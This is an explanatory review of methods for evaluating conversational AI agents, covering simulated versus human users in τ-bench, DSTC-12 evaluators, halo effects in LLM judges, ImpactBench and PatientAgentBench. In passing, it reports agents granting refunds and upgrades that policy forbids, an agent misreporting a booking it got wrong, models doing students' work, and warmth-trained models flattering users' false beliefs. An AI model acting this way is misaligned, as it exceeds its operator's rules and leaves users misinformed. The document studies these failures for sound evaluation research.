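A rater that is equally generous to every agent can still rank them correctly, but one that is more generous to some than to others may not. The study does not show which kind of rater GPT-5.1 is, because all the participants talked to the same agent.

### A pass and a satisfied customer

Zhou and colleagues then compared the survey answers with the pass mark. People judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. The answers to all eight questions had nearly the same distribution for passes as for failures. The researchers conclude that the reward is "largely orthogonal" to quality as people perceive it, meaning that you can learn almost nothing about one from the other.

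For task completion this is slightly too strong. When the researchers sorted people's answers into "yes", "no" and "prevented by policy", the association with the reward had a Cramér's V of 0.168, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. That is weak, but in 495 conversations it corresponds to a chi-squared statistic of about 14. If the conversations were independent, chance would produce a value that high only about once in a thousand times. (They are not quite independent, since three people did each task.)

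Refusals account for some of the pattern. When participants said that policy had prevented the task, the agent passed in 81% of cases, compared with 63.6% overall. The customer and the check may agree about what happened in these cases, even though the customer's answer begins with "no" and the reward is 1. The 33% may include such conversations, in which case it overstates the disagreement.

There are several other reasons why some customers were satisfied with failed conversations. The most important is that a customer cannot see the database. If the agent says that it has moved a flight to Friday but has booked Saturday, the customer may leave happy and discover the mistake at the airport. The check correctly marks the booking as a failure, although the customer is also right that the conversation went well. Participants in this study could see some traces of the agent's tool calls, which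 is more than most customers see, but they had no answer key. Li and colleagues' simulated users similarly misjudged failed web tasks.

A customer may also rate a conversation highly because the agent broke the rules, while the company has good reason to count the same conversation as a failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) examines 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for something the policy forbids, and counts how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores on the airline tasks.

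In other cases the failure is an artefact of the test, because participants work from a hidden brief that a real customer wouldn't have. If a participant forgets half of the brief, the agent cannot complete the task, and the reward is 0 even though the agent did everything the participant asked. This could be common, since Seshadri and colleagues often found the user at fault.

The answer key can also be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks: nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they removed these tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a set of 26 tasks without known faults, excludes tasks whose keys contain wrong passenger details or cancellations that the policy forbids. Sierra has since corrected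 many of the original tasks. In the version that the 451 people used, 25 faulty airline tasks would account for 75 of the 495 conversations, not counting any faulty retail tasks.

Efficiency, smoothness and overall ratings barely differed between passes and failures, and this finding is harder to explain away. Still, a participant's general impression may have influenced all eight ratings (a halo effect), so they don't count as eight independent pieces of evidence. A larger limitation is that everyone talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2, so differences in ratings came mostly from the people, the tasks and luck. A much weaker agent would probably have earned both fewer passes and lower ratings, and including one would then have made the two measures look more closely related.

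The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than "orthogonal". For a given agent, whether the booking is correct and how the customer experienced the conversation are poor predictors of each other, so a developer needs to measure both. Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement comes from errors that customers cannot see by showing participants the final booking and asking them again whether the agent had succeeded.

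### One score for each simulator

Although they criticise the single pass mark, Zhou and colleagues also give each simulator one number, the User-Sim Index:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulator resembles people in style, sharing information, seeking clarification and reacting to errors, respectively. Each is an average of several comparisons of the form 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages are polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of 48. 1.0% of its messages are short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives 7. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's pass rates with the simulator and with people, over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how close the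 simulator's survey answers are to people's.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the three groups of participants with one another. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

The researchers defend the index as a summary that does not replace its six components, all of which they publish. They also repeated the test for five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the ranking stayed the same except that GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, which had been almost level, changed places. This shows the ranking is fairly stable. Weighting the components equally is still a choice, and it makes conversational behaviour two thirds of the index, because four of the six components describe it.

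The components can also offset each other. GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4 have almost identical indices, 62.1 and 62.0, but pass rates with Claude Sonnet 4 differ from those with people by an average of 11 percentage points, and those with GPT-3.5-turbo by 34. GPT-3.5-turbo offsets this mainly by seeking clarification and reacting to errors in a more human way. Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore the better choice for estimating how often an agent will succeed with real customers, which the index doesn't show.

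### How far other studies agree

*SimulatorArena* reaches a more favourable verdict because it tests whether ratings from simulated conversations rank assistants in the same order as people's ratings do. The study collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine assistants for help with mathematics problems or with writing a document. Simulators then held similar conversations, and a language model rated the assistants from 1 to 10. For plain simulators, the rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 in tutoring and 0.55 in writing. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulators had a profile of the individual user, covering habits such as message length and feedback style. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, and a real one more than five dollars.

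This result is compatible with the generous ratings that Zhou and colleagues found, since a correlation ignores any amount that a rater adds to every score. However, each correlation rests on only 27 points, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. The researchers also extracted the profiles from the same conversations whose ratings they wanted to predict, so a profile may partly reflect how that conversation went. For example, a student whose tutor was confusing will look like someone who often asks for clarification. When the researchers used the best simulators to test 18 assistants on writing, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for the interaction. Scores this close do little to distinguish the assistants, though people had also given most of the original nine similar ratings.

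Seshadri and colleagues are closer to the Carnegie Mellon group on the more practical question of whether an agent will pass as often with people as with a simulator. They used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks. Simulated customers were again more polite, with politeness markers in 39.2% of their messages compared with 19.9% of people's. On the full set of retail tasks, changing only the simulator, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the agent's pass rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

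The simulator was easier for the agent than real people on some tasks and harder on others. On tasks that the agent had passed in three of five simulated runs, it passed only 39.0% of the time with American participants. On tasks that it had failed in all five, it passed 30.8% of the time. Part of the second result may be a selection effect. The researchers chose those tasks because every simulated run had failed, and some of the failures may have been bad luck, so the agent might also have passed some runs in a fresh set of simulations.

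The errors also varied between groups of users. The agent passed 50.6% of the time with White Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real pass rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. All 451 participants in the larger study lived in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language, so its averages may hide similar differences.

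All three studies paid their participants, and both τ-bench studies also assigned the goals. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) argues that such comparisons miss a basic difference, because someone told to buy a flight never genuinely decides against it. Chen used 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in a conversation, a simulator read the exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. A language model then classified both the real message and the simulated one.

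The simulator was about right for customers who eventually paid. For those who did not, it showed resistance in 13.5% of messages, compared with 25.1% in reality, and weighed up the purchase in 40.1%, compared with 21.9%. When Chen told the simulator it could lose interest, its average error fell to a fifth, but it now made eventual buyers too reluctant and still made non-buyers too keen by comparison. Sales conversations differ from customer service, where most people arrive wanting something. But customers also give up halfway through refunds, and little would lead τ-bench's simulator or a paid participant with a brief to do the same.

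## The DSTC-12 challenge: scoring the qualities of a conversation separately

A program that scores conversations may show the same halo effect as the τ-bench participants, with one general impression affecting every mark. If its marks for clarity and empathy always rise and fall together, a developer learns no more from the two marks than from one.

In 2025, a track of the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC-12) tested how well automatic evaluators could score ten dimensions of open-ended conversations separately. The challenge is a public competition in which research teams work on the same data and submit their systems for ranking. An earlier paper, *FineD-Eval* (2022) by Chen Zhang and colleagues, trained one evaluator each for coherence, likeability and topic depth, then combined them into a metric that did better than any of the three alone.

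### Ten questions about a conversation

*Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how undergraduates chatted with bots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3 and then filled in a survey about the conversation. For most of the data, the organisers assigned each student a bot and a topic, such as finding an apartment or something bothering the student. Teams developed their evaluators on 185 conversations from 2023 and early 2024. The test set had 120 conversations from late 2024, from only six students.

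The organisers also supplied a baseline, for which they prompted Llama 3 8B, a small language model, to score all ten dimensions in one reply.

| Dimension | Question to the student | Baseline's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Did the chatbot have genuine empathy? | Shows understanding and compassion |
| Trust | Did it seem trustworthy? | Seems trustworthy |
| Skill | Did it seem skilled? | Competent in the subject, accurate and relevant |
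| Talent | Did it seem talented? | Talented in the subject, accurate and relevant |
| Capability | Did it seem capable? | Seems capable of interacting with the user |
| Relevance | Did its responses address the query well? | All responses fit what came before |
| Non-repetition | How repetitive was it? | Avoids unnecessary repetition |
| Proactivity | Did it move the conversation along different topics? | Anticipates the user's needs |
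| Curiosity | How much did it try to get to know you? | Explores the topic or encourages deeper discussion |
| Overall | How was the conversation? | Overall assessment |

In some rows the two columns describe different things. A student would rate a bot highly for curiosity if it asked about their week, but under the baseline's criterion a bot scores well by asking further questions about the topic. Skill, talent and capability are hard to distinguish in either column, so a developer who averaged the ten scores would count competence about three times.

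For each dimension, the organisers calculated the Spearman correlation between an evaluator's scores and the students' ratings. This correlation compares only the order of the conversations, with 1 meaning the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Inflated ratings like those of the simulated τ-bench customers therefore do not lower an evaluator's correlation if the inflation is uniform. The organisers then averaged the absolute values of the ten correlations, because a team might have scored a dimension the wrong way round. They allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so the results do not show what larger models could do.

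### Results

The baseline won with an average of 0.168. Two teams entered this part of the track, and their best averages were 0.150 and 0.136. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues, 2025) describes the four entries of the team that came second, led by the telecoms company Orange. The team trained on half of the 185 conversations and used the other half, the validation set, to choose between versions. For one entry, it prompted a language model separately for each dimension. For another, the regression entry, it trained a much smaller model for each dimension to predict the rating as a number.

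| Dimension | Baseline, test | Prompting, validation | Prompting, test | Regression, validation | Regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.38 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.20 |
| Skill | −0.10 | 0.33 | −0.22 | −0.09 | 0.07 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.13 | −0.21 | 0.24 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.79 | −0.10 |
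| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.15 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Curiosity | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Average without signs | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Average with signs | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Even these averages overstate how well the evaluators did, because they ignore the signs of the correlations. This rewards an evaluator for ranking conversations backwards, and with 120 conversations, random scores would average about 0.07. Orange's classification entry, which sorted conversations into score bands, averaged 0.14 without signs but only 0.01 with them. With signs, the regression entry is level with the baseline, and the team that came third overtakes Orange's prompting entry. With 120 ratings, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.18 in either direction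 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Only four of the baseline's ten correlations do: relevance, non-repetition, curiosity and overall.

The overall rating was among the two best-predicted dimensions for the baseline and for both teams' ranked entries. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) similarly found that language models agreed with human raters better on one overall mark for student essays than on marks for separate traits.

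### Why the correlations were low

Noisy labels are one likely cause. Each conversation has a single rating per dimension, and another student might have rated it quite differently. If two people's empathy ratings of the same conversations correlated at 0.3, an evaluator that predicted the average opinion perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at only √0.3, or about 0.55. Accounts also differ on who the raters were. The organisers describe students rating their own chats, whereas Elizabeth and colleagues understood that crowd workers or lab members had rated them.

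People do disagree this much about conversations. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested automatic judges on several sets of human-rated texts, including whole conversations from an older dataset. On those conversations, one rater's agreement with the others was 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four automatic judges agreed with the combined human ratings at 0.35 and with one another at 0.61. The judges may have been more consistent than the people, or they may have shared a view of conversations that people do not hold. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a common tendency to mark low could each produce this pattern.

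Judges are noisy too. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The total score moved by about one point, but the results for 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss.

The baseline reached 0.39 on non-repetition and roughly zero on proactivity. Both criteria use single ratings, so noise cannot easily explain the difference. Repetition may be easier for students to notice, which would make those ratings more consistent. The baseline's definition of proactivity also differed from the students', as the table of questions shows.

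Other evaluators had the same difficulty with definitions. Elizabeth and colleagues did not have the instructions given to the human raters, which they say would have helped. They told their judge that non-repetition meant not repeating information or questions that the user had already provided, and showed it only the first 40% of each conversation. Its non-repetition scores had a correlation of 0.11 with the human ratings. To get more training data for the regression entry, they took ratings from two older datasets, using "error recovery" for skill and "likeable" for empathy. A student asked about "genuine empathy" may have had something other than likeability in mind. Someone who believes that software has no feelings could give every bot a low rating, however kind its replies.

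Regression's drop from 0.42 on validation to 0.15 on test, ignoring the signs of the correlations, needs further explanation. Most of the drop came from relevance, non-repetition, proactivity and curiosity. Overfitting is plausible because the training data were scarce. Elizabeth and colleagues count about 120 ratings for each of nine dimensions and 58 for the overall score, and only half of these were available for training. However, the validation conversations were not in the training half, so memorising examples would not have produced correlations of 0.7 or 0.8 on them.

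Elizabeth and colleagues also point to the score ranges for these four dimensions, which ran from 0 to 100 in the development data, with most ratings between 6 and 10, and from 1 to 10 in the test data. A uniform change of scale cannot lower a Spearman correlation, but a mixture of scales within the development data could have raised it. Suppose that students rated half of the conversations out of 10 and half out of 100, with no overlap between the two sets of numbers. An evaluator that recognised only which half a conversation belonged to, perhaps from the style of the older bots, would reach a correlation of 0.87 without judging quality. The published ranges and the sharp drop in correlation on exactly these four dimensions fit this explanation but do not prove it.

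Mendonça and colleagues offer another reason. All the automatic evaluators favoured the conversations with Mistral, one of the six bots in the test set, whereas students ranked it much lower. This would be a bias among the evaluators towards one bot's style, which better human labels would only make more visible.

### The halo effect

An evaluator's scores could correlate highly with the students' ratings even if it couldn't tell the dimensions apart. If it used its overall score for all ten dimensions, it would do well on every dimension that tends to rise with the students' overall opinion. To detect this, researchers have to examine how the evaluator's own scores relate to one another.

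A high correlation between a rater's marks for different qualities does not prove a halo effect, because the qualities themselves can be correlated. An agent that writes clearly may also need fewer messages, and an accurate rater would then give it good marks for both clarity and efficiency.

Residual correlation is an attempt to separate the two. A statistical model predicts each mark from the quality of the work, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater. The residual is the actual mark minus the predicted one, divided by its standard deviation. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give a conversation 3.5 for clarity and 3.0 for empathy, but the judge gives 4.5 and 4.0, one point higher on each. If the residuals for clarity and empathy tend to go in the same direction across many conversations, something other than the conversations' general quality is affecting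 both marks. It could be a halo, or a real link between the two qualities that the model's single measure of quality misses.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this method to essays, with hypotheses and rules fixed in advance. Twelve language models each scored 977 Brazilian exam essays three times on five competencies. The raw correlations between a judge's five marks ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. After Sunkavalli subtracted the expected marks, the mean residual correlation was 0.264, with individual judges between 0.15 and 0.49. Much of the raw correlation therefore came from the essays, since writers who are good at one competency tend to be good at others.

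Whether 0.264 is high depends on the comparison. Trained human raters had residual correlations of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another. In the planned comparison, the judges showed barely more halo than people, but the two groups had marked different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed both groups' scores together.

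| Residual correlation | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of English essays | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of English essays | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In this comparison, no judge showed a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. The people and their marks were the same as in the earlier analysis, but their figures rose sharply because the expected marks now came from a model that included the judges. A residual correlation therefore means little outside the analysis that produced it. Sunkavalli added this comparison after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved. The audit gives no credible evidence that language models have a stronger halo than trained raters, and it doesn't settle whether they have a weaker one.

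### Four criteria or one

Haldar, Cho and colleagues studied the question using news summaries in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (November 2026). They had two language models score 1,600 summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Three experts and five crowd workers had already rated each summary on the same criteria. For each source of ratings, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely the scores for one criterion matched those for another. Alpha is 1 for identical scores, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

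| Source of ratings | Mean over the six pairs of criteria | Mean without signs | Closest criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.27 | coherence and relevance (0.52) |
| Crowd workers | 0.45 | 0.45 | all pairs similar (0.36 to 0.57) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | coherence and fluency (0.53) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | 0.21 | coherence, fluency and relevance (0.23 to 0.28) |

The crowd workers gave nearly the same rating on all four criteria. The two judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, but grouped them differently. For example, the experts' scores for consistency and fluency were positively correlated (0.43), while Gemma's were negatively correlated (−0.42). A judge can thus produce four distinct scores that will still mislead a developer who reads them as measures of the experts' four qualities.

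Alpha is a weak measure of separation because it also falls when one criterion gets higher marks than another. If a judge always scored fluency two points above coherence, the two scores would carry the same information, but alpha would still be low. The models' internal activity provides better evidence of separation. Haldar and colleagues identified patterns of activity that distinguished good summaries from bad ones on each criterion. When they repeated the search for the same criterion on different summaries, the patterns overlapped by 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen. The overlap between different criteria was 62% in Gemma and 40% in Qwen.

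On summaries held back for testing, agreement with the experts about fluency was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. Haldar and colleagues suspect their rubric's definition of fluency, which asked for text without formatting problems, because all the summaries were in lower case. Classifiers trained on the experts' ratings reached agreement of 0.56 and 0.60 using the same patterns of activity in the models. That activity therefore contained information about fluency that the models' scores did not reflect.

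The essay audit and the summary study concern finished texts rather than conversations. In a conversation, an agent's empathy may depend on how it reacts to something the user mentioned five messages earlier. The user also takes part in the conversation and may know things about it that the transcript does not show.

Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares chatbots' answers to user prompts, is closer to a conversation, and judges separated the criteria poorly there. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges for an overall preference and for preferences on five criteria. Across the chatbots tested, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying scores that could explain many observed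 ones, grouped correctness, completeness and style into a single "quality" factor.

Better chatbots may really be better on several criteria, so these correlations alone do not establish a halo effect. The researchers therefore also altered the best chatbot's answers. A sarcastic tone cut its overall score by 96%, while a wrong fact in each answer cut it by only 13%, even though the judges noticed the errors.

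In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) returned to the same benchmark and found that judges' scores on supposedly separate criteria largely collapsed into one factor. They also proposed a measure called schematic adherence, which is the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdict that its scores on the stated criteria explain. Schematic adherence can be high even when those scores collapse into one factor. A low value can mean that the judge relied on something outside the rubric, which can happen even when its scores on the criteria are distinct.

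### One criterion at a time

How the judges were prompted may explain part of the difference between these results. Haldar and colleagues used a separate prompt for each criterion and defined all five levels of the scale. In the 2024 study of Arena-Hard-Auto, a judge assessed all five criteria and gave its overall preference together, so it could make its later answers match the earlier ones.

Sunkavalli tested this directly on essays. When six cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. The test was a later addition to the audit, but it is the clearest evidence that separate calls reduce the shared impression.

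It is less clear that separate prompts make the scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three language-model judges with one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. Their main conclusions held in both modes, including that different judges tend to make the same mistakes. At DSTC-12, the baseline scored all ten dimensions in one reply and still beat Orange's separate prompts on the official average, though the two used different models, definitions and portions of the conversation. Separate prompts also require more requests, although Rao and Callison-Burch report that the cost rises by much less than the number of criteria.

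The best prompt wording may depend on whether qualities are scored separately or together. In the essay study of holistic and analytic rubrics, short keyword prompts generally gave better marks for separate traits, while longer descriptions often gave better overall marks. A developer who turns one long rubric into ten separate calls should therefore also test shorter definitions.

Separate calls could also reduce a judge's halo without bringing its scores closer to human ratings, if the human ratings contain a halo too. In the Brazilian essays, the human marks had a residual correlation of 0.48, well above the judges' average. The raters are unidentified, so this may partly reflect differences in how severely they marked. But if part of it is halo, a judge that separates the competencies correctly will agree less with the human marks. Developers who choose the judge with the highest human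 agreement could therefore be choosing the one that best reproduces the raters' general impression, which is a problem if they want to know which quality to improve or plan to use the separate scores as training rewards.

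## Public scorecards: ImpactBench and tests of communication style

Separate scores matter to people choosing an agent as well as to those building one. In October 2026 the MIT Media Lab and several partner universities launched ImpactBench, a public test of how AI models treat the people who talk to them. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) quotes the Media Lab's Pattie Maes, who points out that AI systems, unlike food, don't come with a list of contents.

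ImpactBench summarises each model on a one-page "AI Nutrition Label". The sample labels on the project's website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, start with a grade for overall impact, followed by seven lines for harms the model avoids, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and seven for benefits it promotes, such as learning.

### From a criterion to a grade

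Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues describe the test in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They drew its 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric covers one observable behaviour, which they class as beneficial (460 metrics) or harmful (349).

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains how a criterion for beneficial behaviour, such as offering a learner small steps to attempt alone, becomes a score. An outside expert proposes the criterion, or the team takes it from an existing benchmark. A language model then drafts the metric, and researchers check the draft against its source.

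Another model then writes three situations in which the behaviour could occur, each with a teenage and an adult version. One might involve a student with an essay due the next day. The full scenario specifies who the user is, what they want, a hidden goal that works against the model under test, and several "anchors", points that the conversation must reach at set turns. A user simulator plays the student and makes typos. At an anchor it might ask the model to write just the introduction, and between anchors it improvises. Anchors make the conversations comparable without a fixed script. Disagreement between repeated runs about which objectives the conversation had covered fell from 18.9% to 6.1% with anchors.

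A judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behaviour is present. A model passes a beneficial metric if it is, and a harmful one if it is not. In one case, a model first asked for a student's own ideas but then supplied a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. The results for this criterion would count, along with many others, towards the letter grade for "Promotes learning & skill development". Ten models each go through six scenarios for each of 809 metrics, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

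The simulated customers in τ-bench were mostly too easy on the agent. Here MIT Media Lab instructs the simulated user to probe for failures, and experts who reviewed a sample of conversations thought that 70.9% put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The scores therefore measure how well a model holds up under pressure, not how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### What the models did

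| Pass rate, average of ten models | Beneficial behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The two columns are most useful for physical health. Models often gave helpful information, but they also offered diagnoses and recommended medication without involving a clinician. The two pass rates average 54%, close to the 50% for agency and purpose, and that average would hide how well models helped and how poorly they showed restraint. In emotional conversations, models likewise encouraged healthy coping but avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7% of the time. They met the criterion about small steps 26.7 points less often with teenagers than with adults.

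A label can still omit an important result. None of the seven harms on the sample labels concerns learning, although the worst figure in the table was for harmful behaviour in that area. A parent who sees a decent grade for promoting learning could miss that the model also tends to do the student's work.

The judge may explain part of the gap between 68.7% and 53.1%. A judge that reports behaviours too readily will raise the pass rate for beneficial metrics and lower it for harmful ones. If it never missed a behaviour but wrongly reported the behaviour in 15.6% of the conversations that lacked it, this would create the entire gap, with only about 7.5% of all verdicts wrong. The project's own experts disagreed with 6.9% of the verdicts they checked. It is unlikely that all the errors are false reports, but a weaker tendency to over-report could explain part of the gap, though not a result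 as low as 16.3%.

An outside panel also reviewed 18 of the 809 metrics. The majority of its experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. Agreement among the experts ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, and they considered the examples adequate in only 60.6% of assessments. So for some of these behaviours, people have not agreed on what counts as a pass. MIT Media Lab says that several definitions remain under review, and cautions that passing a metric about supporting users' agency does not show that users become more independent.

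### Helpful, or good to talk to

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon test of health agents, scores how an agent communicates separately from how much it helps. Ten models talked to simulated patients in the same 1,200 cases, with tools for tasks such as booking appointments and requesting refills. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

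Clinical helpfulness covers health education, empathy, shared decisions and advice the patient did not think to ask for. Conversational quality covers brevity, clarity, a neutral tone without presumptuous empathy, and asking one question at a time. An agent that adds a paragraph of useful advice can therefore score higher on helpfulness but lower on conversational quality. Across the ten models, the two scores mostly rose together, with a correlation of about 0.78.

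| Average score (1 to 5) | Weight | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety | 2.0 | 3.52 | 3.43 |
| Workflow accuracy | 1.6 | 3.95 | 4.02 |
| Triage quality | 1.4 | 2.66 | 2.80 |
| Clinical helpfulness | 1.4 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| Task completion | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.52 |
| Conversational quality | 0.9 | 4.39 | 3.65 |
| Weighted average | | 3.71 | 3.63 |

The two models are almost equally helpful, but Gemini's conversational quality is much better. The researchers gave this criterion the lowest weight because they regard it as a matter of convenience more than clinical risk. Yet it accounts for nearly all of Gemini's lead in the weighted average, since the differences on the other five criteria almost cancel out. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that Gemini was the better clinical agent, although Haiku more often asked the right questions before acting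 (47% of its conversations passed on triage, against 36% for Gemini).

Small differences in these scores are less reliable than large ones. Licensed clinicians' ratings were within one point of the judges' in 79% to 93% of cases, which is close enough to support large gaps between models but not the 0.03 gap between the top two models' averages. Those two models were also the judges, and although the researchers hid the names of the models being tested, they acknowledge that a judge may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own.

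### Warmer models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how changing an agent's tone affects its accuracy. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The training did not use user ratings, although training on user approval can also produce flattery.

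Ibrahim and colleagues asked the original and the warm models questions with checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. As an example, the researchers say that most models will dismiss the idea that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warmer model may call coughing "an interesting response" to one.

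Some versions of the questions came with a personal remark, a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London") or both.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

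These averages come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the larger increases must come from particular models and conditions. Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief.

Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible for the increase in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise rewrites of the same replies, error rates changed by between −13 and +3 points. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing models to be warm, without training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

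The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with their originals, which is a weakness of the experiment. If GPT-4o softened some corrections as it made them friendlier, the models could have learned the softening directly from the rewritten messages. The models also date from 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm will have this drawback. They suggest training that rewards warmth and accuracy together.

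The experiment supports separate scores, since a test of warmth alone would have recorded a clear improvement. It also shows that the choice of scores matters. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop in knowledge for Llama-8b, and they refused harmful requests about as often. A scorecard covering warmth, knowledge, mathematics and safety would therefore have shown a gain in warmth with almost no losses. To reveal the warm models' lower factual accuracy, it would also need to measure accuracy in ordinary conversation, preferably with users who are sad or mistaken.

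### Three agents without a winner

Even a complete and accurate profile doesn't tell a buyer which agent to choose. Suppose three agents have the following scores out of ten.

| Agent | Clarity | Empathy | Efficiency | Total | Total with clarity doubled | Total with efficiency doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 29 | 26 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 | 21 | 28 | 26 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 24 | 30 |

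From best to worst, the order is A-B-C on clarity, B-C-A on empathy and C-A-B on efficiency. If the buyer compares the agents in pairs and prefers whichever wins on more criteria, the buyer will prefer A to B for clarity and efficiency, B to C for clarity and empathy, and C to A for empathy and efficiency. Whichever agent the buyer picks, another is better on two of the three criteria.

The same pattern occurs in PatientAgentBench. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 on clinical safety and triage, GPT-5.5 beats Claude Sonnet 5 on clinical safety and conversational quality, and Sonnet 5 beats Opus 4.8 on conversational quality and triage. Two of the differences are only 0.02 points, so the pattern could disappear in another run. It also disappears if all six dimensions count, because Opus then beats GPT-5.5 on five, and Opus and Sonnet each win three against each other. The choice of published criteria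 can therefore determine whether there is a winner.

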